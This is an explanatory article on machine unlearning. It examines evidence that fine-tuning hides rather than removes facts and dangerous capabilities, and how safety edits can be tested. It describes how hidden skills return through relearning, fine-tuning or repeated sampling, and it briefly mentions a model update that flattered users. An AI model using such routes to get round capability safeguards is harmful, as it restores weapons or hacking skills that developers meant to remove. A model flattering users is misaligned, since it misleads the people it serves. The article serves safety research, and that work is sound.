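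Experiments on image classifiers suggest how much a probe can learn by itself. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) describes a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on random labels to forget airplanes. Its accuracy on airplanes fell to nearly zero within the first few steps, while the accuracy of a linear probe hardly changed. But a probe attached to a network that had never seen the class also recognized many of the forgotten images. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, reported in *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), a probe on a model retrained without one class reached 45.1% accuracy on that class, far above the 10% expected from guessing. Features learned from nine classes are evidently good enough for a probe to learn much of the tenth.

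Probe accuracy therefore needs a baseline. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) treats it as a lower bound on what the activations carry, provided it is compared with a suitable null result. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the null result is 45.1%, and several unlearning methods left the forgotten class much easier to recover than that. Zhang and colleagues had no comparable model that lacked the skill of judging entailment, so their probes can't distinguish a surviving skill from generally useful features.

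It is easier to test whether a model retains arbitrary facts than whether it retains a skill. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trained a small decoder to produce answers from a model's activations, using part of the forget set, and tested it on the rest. If the facts are unrelated, the decoder can't learn the remaining answers from the ones it has seen. The decoder still recovered sensitive content at test time across several unlearning methods and benchmarks. Splitting the data this way doesn't help with a skill, because a probe could learn the skill from one part and use it on the other, even if the model no longer had it.

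### Moving activations between models

A probe can find information that the network never uses, and activation patching tests whether the network does use it. Researchers run one model on a question and save its activations at some layer. Then they run another model on the same question, replace its activations at that layer with the saved ones, and let the remaining layers compute the answer. If the answer changes, the saved activations contained the information that changed it.

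In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) used activation patching to find where an answer forms in a language model. They compared a model that had learned facts about fictional authors with one that had not. The uninformed model predicted 61% of the answer tokens, many of which are common words. When they replaced its activations at a single position with those of the informed model, it predicted all the answer tokens. Patching at the last layer would always work, but it often worked at an intermediate layer, which varied widely between questions. The answer had already formed by that layer, and the later layers only had to read it out. Unlearning can therefore change a model's answers by disrupting the readout while the answer still forms in the middle of the network.

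Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, examined which parts of a network unlearning changes. They treat a feed-forward layer as a kind of memory with the output

*m*₁*v*₁ + *m*₂*v*₂ + … + *m*ₙ*v*ₙ

The value vectors *v*ᵢ are fixed weights that hold the stored content. The coefficients *m*ᵢ depend on the input and determine how strongly the layer uses each vector. The researchers made Llama 2 and OLMo forget ten well-known concepts each, such as Harry Potter. They then restored the original value vectors, coefficients or attention outputs, five layers at a time, and measured recovery as

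1 − (error after restoring) / (error before restoring)

where the error is the mean squared difference from the original model's logits. Restoring the value vectors recovered less than 0.001. Restoring the coefficients in the last two or three layers recovered at least 0.8, and restoring coefficients and attention together recovered more than 0.9.

The combined result shows that unlearning changed the stored content very little. The value vectors in that test were still the ones left by unlearning, and they produced nearly the original output once the right coefficients selected them. The two extreme results are weaker evidence on their own. The 0.001 result doesn't show that the vectors survived, because even intact vectors would be useless if the coefficients no longer selected them. The restored coefficients came from the original model, so they carried some of its knowledge.

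Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, turned patching into a score from 0 for intact to 1 for erased. It requires the original model, the unlearned model and a model retrained without the forget set:

1. Run the original model on a question and its answer, and record the log-probability of the answer.
2. At one layer, replace the original model's activations with those of the retrained model, and measure how much the log-probability drops. Call this Δ₁.
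3. Do the same with the unlearned model's activations. Call this drop Δ₂.
4. Divide Δ₂ by Δ₁ and limit the result to the range from 0 to 1.
5. Average the results over the layers, weighted by Δ₁, and skip layers where Δ₁ is 0.05 or less.

The score uses the retrained model as a baseline, which most probe studies lack. The score also gives sensible results when the right result is known. Three models that had never seen 10%, 50% and 100% of the forget set scored 0.15, 0.50 and 1.00, respectively.

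The weaker tests can overstate erasure. In one example, a model trained to prefer "I don't know" had supposedly forgotten that an author wrote historical fiction. The logit lens, which decodes each layer through the model's final output step, gave an erasure score of 0.80, while patching gave 0.21. Unlearning had apparently distorted the activations so that the fixed output step could no longer decode them, but the original model's remaining layers still could.

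Scores varied widely with the kind of replacement answer. Direct training on "I don't know" scored 0.25, gradient difference scored 0.52, and a method that rewards plausible wrong answers scored 0.82. The threshold that best separated models that had seen the facts from models that hadn't was 0.77. Lee and colleagues did not test random labels. Plausible wrong answers are the closest available comparison, and training on them seems to remove more of the knowledge than training on a stock refusal.

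In one model trained on "I don't know", yes/no questions scored 0.62 on average, while every other type of question scored below 0.05. The researchers suggest that "I don't know" partly negates a "yes" but is unrelated to an answer such as a book title. That would be relevant to noise training, which often uses yes/no questions, but the average comes from only 21 questions. The average may also be unstable, because a retrained model can guess many yes/no answers, which makes Δ₁ small.

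### Changes in the later layers

In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) compared activations before and after unlearning without patching them. They taught Qwen2.5-7B facts about fictional authors in one of five languages, then trained it to refuse questions about some of them. When they asked the same question in two languages, the activations in the early and middle layers were about as similar after unlearning as before. The similarity changed only in the later layers.

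This fits the view that unlearning mainly affects the readout, but it is weaker evidence than patching. Xiang and colleagues warn that similar activations don't prove that the model retrieves the same facts. Even unrelated questions had very similar activations by this measure. In a different analysis, the unlearned model's activations for Chinese questions had clearly separated from the earlier ones by layer 10, so the change is hard to call late. The activations also didn't return to those of the model that had never learned the facts. This is evidence against a simple reversal of learning, though a model could lose a fact without returning to its earlier state.

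Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for the opposing contributions that the two-weight example produces. They estimated a neuron's influence on an answer by multiplying its activation by the derivative of the answer's probability with respect to that activation. A positive result means the neuron supports the answer. Common unlearning methods, applied to facts about celebrities, left most of the supporting influence in place and increased the opposing influence. This measure only describes the effect of small changes in activation, so it can't establish that particular neurons store a fact.

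A second experiment strengthens this interpretation. The researchers unlearned facts with gradient difference, then retrained the model on a tenth of the forget set and tested it on other supposedly unlearned facts. Accuracy on those rose from 0% to 48%, but only to 15% when the researchers had added a penalty on new opposing influence during unlearning. The opposing neurons seem to have helped hide the facts.

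None of the patching and influence studies used noise training. They show that other kinds of fine-tuning often hide facts, which makes it more plausible that noise training hides the skill too, but training on random answers may change the network differently.

### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Probes and patches only test the activations, so Deeb and Roger used a stronger test that changes the weights. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn a set of facts, divided the facts into five groups of 157, retrained the model on four, and tested it on the fifth.

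The design depends on the facts being unrelated. Knowing that the arcade game Pac-Man came out in 1980 doesn't help anyone work out when Juan Carlos became king of Spain. If retraining on some dates restores the others, the model must have had them already, and the retraining only undid whatever kept it from outputting them. This avoids the main problem with an ordinary relearning test, which is that the model may be learning the answers again.

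Three of the four sets of questions covered knowledge from pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, general knowledge from MMLU, and a version of the hazardous-knowledge test WMDP from which the researchers had removed related questions. The fourth paired invented names with random birth years, which the researchers first taught the model by fine-tuning.

One of the three unlearning methods was close to noise training. For each question, the researchers wrote a sentence for every incorrect option and trained the model on all of them. For the question about Juan Carlos, whose options were 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978, these sentences would give every year except 1975. This is similar to the incorrect-only target described earlier. The researchers compared this method with gradient difference and RMU, and set the strength of each so that performance on other material fell by at most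 5%. Unlearning used ordinary sentences, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions.

They measured the result as a recovery rate:

accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

The original model was also retrained, so practice with multiple-choice questions can't explain the recovery. The recovery rate for knowledge from pretraining was at least 88% for all three methods. For the invented birthdays, it was below 35% after training on incorrect answers or gradient difference, but still high after RMU.

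Both figures need adjusting for guessing, since each question has four options. If the original model scored 80%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% means an accuracy of 70%. That is 45 points above guessing, compared with 55 for the original, so about 82% of the knowledge came back. With the birthdays, if the original got nearly all of them right, a model that only guessed would have a recovery rate of about 25%.

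Deeb and Roger also retrained a model that had never learned the birthdays, and its best score was 31.2%. Most of the excess over 25% may come from picking the highest score across several learning rates and passes, since some scores will be high by luck. A recovery rate below 35% is therefore close to what a model with no information would get. By this test, training on incorrect answers left little recoverable trace of the birthdays.

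For pretrained knowledge, the results of training on incorrect answers are harder to interpret than those of the other methods. This training lowered accuracy less, so there was less to recover. The correct option is also the only one that never appears in the false sentences, so retraining could in principle teach a model to pick the option it finds least likely. Recovery on birthdays was low, which suggests that this did not happen in that case.

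In the MMLU experiment, retraining restored correct answers to the test questions even though the retraining questions came from different subject categories. Whatever hid the answers was therefore probably not specific to each subject. This fits the kind of shared mechanism a randomizing rule would need, but it could equally be a general tendency to avoid correct answers.

### How much a failed recovery shows

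The birthdays might still be in the weights if the network had learned to hide each one separately. Retraining on four groups would then undo the hiding for those groups only.

To examine this possibility, Deeb and Roger built a model that certainly still had the information. They taught it people's birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and unlearned some of the birthdays by training only the second half. The retain set was other people's birthdays, so the model had to hide particular people's birthdays instead of birthdays in general. Unlearning lowered accuracy on the unlearned birthdays from about 98% to 35%, and accuracy on the retained ones was 82%. After retraining on some of the unlearned birthdays, the model got 83% of the remaining unlearned ones right.

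The test can therefore detect at least one fairly selective kind of hiding, so the low recovery in the main experiment is stronger evidence of removal. But the researchers needed many attempts to produce this model, and hiding that arises naturally may work differently.

The birthday result was also sensitive to the data. An earlier version of the dataset accidentally listed a few names more than once, with different birthdays, and with that version retraining did recover the information after unlearning. When the researchers replaced the duplicates, most of the recovery disappeared for two of the unlearning methods, incorrect answers and gradient difference. A few duplicates had a surprisingly large effect, and a finding that depends on one small invented dataset needs replication.

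### Why pretrained facts came back and birthdays did not

The simplest explanation is that the model stores the historical date redundantly. The date of a famous event appears many times in pretraining, in different wordings and next to related facts, while an invented birthday appears only in a few similar sentences during a short round of fine-tuning. Unlearning on similar sentences may therefore reach most of what the model stored about the birthday, but only one of the many ways it can recall the historical date. Krishnan and colleagues found that frequent facts are harder to unlearn, which supports this explanation.

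Pretrained facts may also be easier to work out from other knowledge. A model that has lost the date of Juan Carlos's accession may still know that he succeeded Franco, who died in 1975. Retraining would then encourage it to infer the date from that knowledge, so a correct answer would not prove that the original fact had survived. Deeb and Roger chose facts that don't reveal one another, but it is much harder to rule out every clue elsewhere in the pretraining text, a problem that random birthdays don't have.

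Deeb and Roger also suggest that fine-tuning may change a model only superficially, so that further training easily reverses the change. These explanations are compatible, and the experiment can't separate them. One way to separate them would be to add invented facts to the pretraining text at different frequencies and then run the same retraining test.

RMU left the birthdays recoverable, so facts learned in fine-tuning are not automatically easy to remove. This complicates any explanation based only on how the model learned the facts. RMU disrupts the activations for a whole kind of text and never trains on particular answers, so it may leave the association between a name and a year intact, whereas training on a wrong year acts on it directly.

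The science skill in the opening example is closer to the pretrained facts, because the model learned most of it in pretraining. A developer who trains on a thousand coin flips should therefore expect the training to hide the skill more than remove it. This is an inference from results on facts. Deeb and Roger's test doesn't apply to skills, because retraining a model on some coding problems, for instance, would teach it to solve others even if it had lost the ability completely.

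### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

The idea that fine-tuning is superficial comes from Jain, Kirk and colleagues (*Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, 2023). They argue that fine-tuning rarely changes a pretrained capability *C* and usually adds a small transformation *g*, which they call a wrapper, so the model computes *g*(*C*(*x*)) instead of *C*(*x*).

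They tested this on a small language model that had learned to count letters in a string. In one experiment, the model was good at counting the letter *a* but had rarely been trained to count *b*. They fine-tuned it to count *b* on strings that always contained exactly one more *b* than *a*. The easiest solution is to count *a* and add one, so the wrapper here is *g*(*n*) = *n* + 1. The fine-tuned model did badly when asked to count *a*, as if it had lost the skill.

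After fine-tuning with a small learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the ability to count *a*, and a linear probe could still find the number of *a*'s in the activations. The model needed about 3,000 steps of retraining to count *a* perfectly again. A comparison model that had learned to count *b* from the start needed about 4,500, even with a larger learning rate. The old ability therefore gave the fine-tuned model a head start, though not an enormous one.

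Even in this setting, stronger fine-tuning can damage the underlying capability rather than only hide it. With a larger learning rate, the probe recovered the number of *a*'s less reliably.

The researchers also tried to delete a capability. They took language models that could write children's stories with features such as a plot twist, and fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. One of the three procedures included a randomisation step, so it loosely resembles noise training. The researchers compared these models with one that had never seen stories with twists in pretraining. The table shows the share of stories with a twist when they trained the models to write twists again. The fine-tuned models differ in the learning rate used to remove the twists.

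| Model | Before | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation, one learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Randomisation, another learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never saw twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

All three models started at 12%, so the deletion would have looked completely successful from their outputs alone, but the fine-tuned models relearned faster. Nearly every percentage in the experiment is a multiple of one sixteenth, which suggests that the researchers judged only 16 stories at each point. If so, the fine-tuned models led by just two to four stories after 30 steps. The losses are better evidence, because those of the fine-tuned models fell quickly, within 30 to 300 steps, and those of the comparison models never fell as low.

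If the wrapper account is right, probes should still work on the noise-trained Llama 2, and the model should relearn quickly. Zhang and colleagues found both. But a wrapper should also be small and confined to a few parts of the network, and nobody seems to have checked whether removing a few neurons restores the answers after training on random labels.

### How an erased concept returns in a small network

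Researchers can see a skill return in a large model without knowing which weights restored it. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, used two-layer networks whose weights they could read directly. Each network learned to recognize whether an input satisfied at least one of several clauses, such as "variables 3, 7, 9 and 0 are all true". For each clause, some first-layer neurons had large positive weights on its variables, so the clause was visible in the weights.

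Gradient ascent erased one clause while preserving the others, and it barely changed the direction of the erased clause's weights. The cosine distance between the old and new weights was at most 0.002, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means perpendicular. The network no longer recognized the clause, but its weights still encoded it.

The networks were then trained only on the other clauses. After erasure by gradient ascent, the ability to recognize the erased clause returned in 46% of cases within 60 passes through the data. After erasure by task vectors, a method that subtracts the weight changes produced by learning the clause, it returned in 83%. The new training data contained no examples of the clause, so the networks must have kept the information needed to recognize it.

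To see how this happened, the researchers compared two changes in the weights. Let *d*₀ be the step from the erased network back to the original one, and *d* the change during the later training. They divided *d* into a part parallel to *d*₀ and a part perpendicular to it, and calculated

parallel fraction = ‖*d*∥‖ / ‖*d*‖

For a clause with four variables, a random change would give an average fraction of about 0.42. After erasure with task vectors and training on unrelated clauses, the average fractions were between 0.96 and 1.00. The weights moved along the line between the erased and the original network instead of drifting at random.

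The fraction doesn't show which way the weights moved along that line, so it would also be 1 if they had moved further from the original network. The clause returned, which suggests that the weights mostly moved back. The fractions were almost as high for the clauses that the researchers had not erased, so training probably restored something the clauses shared, such as the overall strength of the neurons, and this brought back the erased clause.

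These networks are tiny, and Kodama and colleagues did not train them on random labels. But the results match the two-weight example, in which the answer survives because one weight cancels another. The only networks that never recovered the target clause from training on the other clauses were those trained from scratch to imitate the original without any data on the target clause.

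## What this means for removing dangerous capabilities

A safety edit changes a trained model's weights to remove or suppress a dangerous capability. Suppose the developer from the opening example wants a model to stop helping people make viruses more dangerous, and trains it on coin-flip answers to a thousand yes/no virology questions. The model now scores 50% on those questions. Whether the edit made anyone safer depends on what the model learned.

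### How the edit can fail

If the model memorized new responses to the thousand questions, it still answers all the others. Someone planning an attack would probably ask for a laboratory procedure or advice on why an experiment failed, not yes/no questions. A change in how the model chooses between "yes" and "no" may not affect its ability to give that help.

If the model learned a rule to randomize its answers, the harm falls on ordinary users. A doctor who asks whether two drugs interact gets a random answer that is right half the time, so the fault is hard to notice. A refusal would be safer. The edit can also leave the targeted capability intact while damaging another, as it did when Llama 2 kept its ability in science but lost its skill at entailment.

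If training a model to output noise only suppresses a dangerous capability, the model can pass every test of its answers and still regain the capability after a little more training. How much this matters depends on who can train the model.

### Hosted models and published weights

A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, and users only send it text and read the replies. They can't change the weights, so a hidden skill stays hidden as long as no prompt brings it out. The developer can also filter questions and answers, check who the customers are, and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, which OpenAI returned to an earlier version in 2025 after outside testers found that an update made it flatter users and encourage self-harm.

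Hiding is therefore often good enough for a hosted model. However, some companies let customers fine-tune hosted models, which can override the safeguards. The hiding may also be incomplete. Suppose noise training leaves the correct answer with a probability of 0.56. A user who asks once learns very little, but one who takes the majority of 101 independent answers will be right about 89% of the time. If the service displays the probabilities, a single query is enough to see which answer the model favors.

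A developer who publishes a model's weights loses all of these controls. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that only one skilled person has to remove a safeguard, because that person can then share the altered model with everyone else. It also cites unlearning methods that failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. The removed skill could return by accident when a company fine-tunes the model on its own documents.

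Enough training can undo any safeguard, so Casper and colleagues think the realistic aim is to make harmful fine-tuning take more effort than it is worth. A natural standard is that restoring the skill should take as much effort as teaching it to a model that never had it.

### Copying a model that never had the skill

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a better target for the outputs could meet this standard. It used the ideal target, the output of a retrained model, and applied distillation, which trains one model (the student) to reproduce the output probabilities of another (the teacher).

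There were two versions of the experiment, both with small language models:

| | Language | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Skill to keep | English | Addition and subtraction |
| Skill to remove | Korean | Multiplication and division |
| Size of each model | 100 million weights | 300 million weights |
| Original model's training data | 1 billion tokens of English and 1 billion of Korean | All four operations, mixed with English text |
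| Retrained model's training data | 1 billion tokens of English | Addition and subtraction, mixed with English text |

The retrained model was the teacher for two students. One started as a copy of the original model, so it already had the unwanted skill (Korean or multiplication), and the other started from random weights. Both learned to match the teacher's outputs almost perfectly on both the unwanted and wanted skills.

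The researchers then tried to teach each model the unwanted skill in 500 training steps. They repeated this with ten learning rates and, at every point in training, used the result from the rate that had worked best for the attacker. The student that started as the original model relearned the skill quickly, while the one that started from random weights took about as long as the retrained model.

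Matching outputs is not enough to remove a skill. The gradient, *p* − *q*, is zero once the outputs match, so training stops changing whatever remains of the skill inside the network. A newly initialized student starts without the skill, and the teacher's outputs contain no Korean for it to learn.

This applies to any output target. Coin flips, uniform targets and the maximum-entropy loss reward different outputs, but none of them directly rewards removing stored knowledge. If training on the retrained model's own outputs can't make an edit durable, a developer shouldn't expect cleverer noise to do so.

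Despite this result, training on outputs may sometimes remove a capability. Deeb and Roger recovered very little knowledge of the invented birthdays after training on incorrect answers. Weight decay can also erase weights no longer needed to produce the outputs, although the language runs used it and Korean still came back quickly.

### Unlearning first and copying afterwards

A developer who wants to edit a large model has no retrained model to copy, so Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with teachers made by ordinary unlearning. With the maximum-entropy loss, accuracy on multiplication and division fell from 87% to 1.3% in ten updates, while addition and subtraction fell from 88% to 80%. In the language version, the loss on Korean text rose from 3.47 to 12.38. Giving equal probability to each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary would produce a loss of 12.45,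 so the model's predictions on Korean text had become almost uniform.

These models still relearned the skills quickly. But students distilled from them, starting from random weights, relearned much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as the retrained model. The weakest result came from RMU in arithmetic, where the teacher was already poor before distillation, scoring 62% on the wanted operations and 6.8% on the unwanted ones.

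This is encouraging for noise training, because the noise would only have to produce the right behaviour in the teacher, and a student trained to copy that behaviour would not learn the hidden skill. But copying helps only if the teacher has learned to hide the skill. If the teacher instead memorized a thousand answers, it would still answer new virology questions correctly and could pass that knowledge on. If it learned a rule for randomizing its answers, the student would copy that rule too, along with any damage to other tasks.

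Copying into a fresh model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues tried damaging the edited model instead of starting over. They call the method UNDO. It replaces the edited weights *θ* with

(1 − *α*)*θ* + *αβN*

where *N* is a set of random starting weights, *α* controls how much of the edited model to discard, and *β* scales the randomness. This noise goes into the weights and has nothing to do with random answers. The damaged model then learns from the undamaged one until it recovers at least 95% of its performance on the wanted skill, or until it has made one pass through the pretraining data.

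Damaging the weights more made relearning slower, but the damage took longer to repair. In the language experiment, even *α* = 0.2 helped noticeably, while the arithmetic experiment needed at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% as much compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. The value of *β* mattered little, so shrinking the old weights seems to provide much of the benefit.

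The method was less impressive on a real pretrained model. Lee and colleagues applied a mild version to Gemma 2 2B to remove the hazardous knowledge tested by WMDP. It slowed relearning, but general knowledge, measured by MMLU, was 4.88% lower on average. Other methods offered a similar trade-off. They attribute the weaker result to the short repair phase, which used text equal to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data. That is plausible, but testing it would require a longer run.

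### Leaving the material out of training

If a model never learned something, that knowledge can't be hidden in its weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without text about the biology behind biological weapons. The filter flagged documents containing suspicious terms, and in one version a small classifier then checked some of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute, and the researchers saw no drop in performance on unrelated subjects.

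They then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the missing material, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning the filtered models on ordinary Wikipedia text did not give them the missing knowledge. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a method related to RMU that redirects a model's activations on dangerous text.

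In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. An unfiltered model could match the largest token-filtered model's loss on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for the largest document-filtered model. Token filtering slightly reduced knowledge of biology, the nearest subject, but not of others.

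They also compared filtering with unlearning. To catch up with an unfiltered model on medical text, the largest model needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens after token removal as after RMU. After document filtering, it needed only 1.5 times as many as after RMU, a much smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues found. But O'Brien and colleagues tested answers to questions about biological threats, while this study measured how well a model predicts medical papers, which cover a far broader subject.

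Filtering can also fail. Casper and colleagues cite an ineffective attempt for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, and report that filtering seems to work better for whole fields of science than for tendencies such as toxicity. A filtered model can also use dangerous information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models biology abstracts that contained the answers, the models answered well.

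In an experiment directly relevant to training with wrong answers, they rewrote biology papers to contain false information and added them to the training data, expecting the models to become even harder to retrain. The false papers gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that the models learned enough of the subject's language to exploit weaknesses in the test.

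### Skills built from harmless knowledge

Hacking is a harder case than biology because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. Moonshot, a Chinese AI lab, removed material about cyberattacks when training its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The cuts covered both the training text and the practice environments for reinforcement learning, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026).

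Removing material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training had a small effect on its hacking skills. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), an article for The Next Web, reports the results of Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model solved 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%. The released model therefore gained about 48 percentage points over Kimi K3, compared with 57 for the version trained with the material.

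Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so the new model started with whatever K3 had already learned about attacks, and its results don't test filtering alone. But K3 was fairly poor at these tasks, and most of the improvement probably came from better programming and planning in general. No filter could remove those skills without making the model much less useful.

*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* anticipated this difficulty. It distinguishes knowledge from a capability, which combines many pieces of knowledge and may be dangerous even if every piece is harmless. A model that has forgotten a particular exploit could work it out again from basic programming concepts, and one that has forgotten one way to make a toxic chemical might find another, perhaps one harder to detect. The paper has no experiments showing how often this happens, but the Kimi result suggests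 that the concern is realistic for hacking.

The same paper warns that a model which no longer understands security flaws may write code that contains them, and that one which can't recognize dangerous chemistry may not know when to refuse. Rathi and Radford found some evidence against the second worry. After training to refuse medical questions, their token-filtered models refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable increase in refusals elsewhere. Apparently, noticing that a subject is unfamiliar is enough for a model to refuse. But the filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer couldn't easily set different rules for the two.

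### Why anyone would still edit a finished model

The main drawback of filtering is that it has to happen before training. If the filter misses something, the developer may find out only at the end of a long and expensive run. Many developers also build on models that others have trained, so they can't control the pretraining data. An edit to a trained model can take minutes, and the developer can repeat it when a new danger appears.

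An edit can also stop an attack that filtering can't. In the test with biology abstracts, circuit breaking stopped models from using answers given in the prompt. Combining the two methods also protected better against several other attacks, but no combination withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the information in the prompt.

Developers often distil a large model into a smaller one to save money. Editing the large model first adds little to the cost, and the two steps together might remove more of a dangerous capability than the edit alone. For a hosted model, an edit is worthwhile even if it only makes a skill harder to reach, provided it does little damage to other skills and the developer doesn't drop other safeguards because of it.

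### What laboratories and official bodies say

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), prepared for an international summit in Seoul, presented unlearning as a way to remove capabilities that could help with weapons and cyberattacks. It added that the methods often fail to remove them robustly and may have side effects. Later that year, *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) questioned the assumption that a developer can single out a topic such as synthetic biology and remove it.

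By 2026, these documents mostly treat unlearning as a research problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for unlearning that better resists tampering and for tests of open-weight models under malicious fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues, several of them from the UK AI Security Institute, list tamper-resistant unlearning among the open technical problems.

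Tse and colleagues give laboratories the most specific advice. Their framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models. They describe data filtering as one of the most durable defences available, and say unlearning tends to obscure knowledge rather than remove it. They recommend that developers attack a model with fine-tuning and other changes before publishing its weights, and judge it by the worst result. If the risk is tolerable only with safeguards, the developer can keep the model hosted or release it in stages. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to selected security partners, then to a wider group of users, and later as published weights.

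A noise edit that has passed only a test of its answers would not meet this standard for published weights.

### How to test a noise edit

Before the edit, the developer should write down which knowledge has to go and which has to stay, and decide how long to train. Stopping when test accuracy reaches 50% would produce the same misleading scores as in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. The evaluation could then go as follows:

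1. Test new questions on the dangerous subject in several formats, including yes/no, multiple choice, fill-in-the-blank and written answers. Remove questions that a model can guess without knowledge. On the biology part of WMDP, O'Brien and colleagues got 46% just by choosing the longest answer, where random guessing gives 25%.
2. Test a grid of other tasks. Some should share the layout of the training questions but not the subject, some the subject's harmless neighbours, and some neither. In a grid of 20 tasks, about one will seem to have changed by luck at the usual 5% threshold, so repeat the edit with different random answers.
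3. Record entropy and the share of each answer as well as accuracy, before and after the edit.
4. Make a control edit of equal size by training another copy on the correct answers to the same questions, as in the experiment proposed earlier.
5. Train linear probes on the edited model, on the original, and on a model that never learned the subject.
6. Run a relearning test on the same three models, once with dangerous material and once with ordinary text. Try several learning rates and count the best one for the attacker.

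The fifth and sixth steps require a model without the skill, which experiments on noise training have lacked. O'Brien and colleagues have published a close substitute: a pair of filtered and unfiltered models with the same architecture, trained on the same amount of text. At least for biology, a researcher could apply a noise edit to the unfiltered model and judge the result against the filtered one. The match isn't perfect, because the filter also removed some harmless documents and probably missed some dangerous ones.

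| Result | What it counts against |
|---|---|
| Accuracy falls to chance on new questions in every format | Memorization |
| The model fails on the training questions but does as well as before on new ones | Task-specific forgetting and a randomizing rule |
| Other tasks keep both their accuracy and their entropy | A randomizing rule |
| Other tasks get worse, but just as much after the control edit | A randomizing rule as the explanation, since general damage would be enough |
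| Entropy rises sharply on other tasks after the noise edit only | Task-specific forgetting, and general damage as the whole explanation |
| Probes do much better than on the model that never had the skill | Removal of the knowledge |
| The skill returns after training on ordinary text | Removal of the knowledge |
| Relearning takes as long as in the model that never had the skill | Hiding |

Some results will fall between these rows. For example, a model might fail on new multiple-choice questions about viruses but still answer the same questions accurately in free text. The edit has then generalized across the subject in only one format, and it has failed for safety purposes.

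How much fast relearning matters also depends on how the model is released. Suppose the edited model relearns the skill in 100 fine-tuning steps, while the filtered model needs 5,000. A developer who hosts the model and offers no fine-tuning might still keep the edit as one safeguard among several, but a developer about to publish the weights should assume that users will have the skill.
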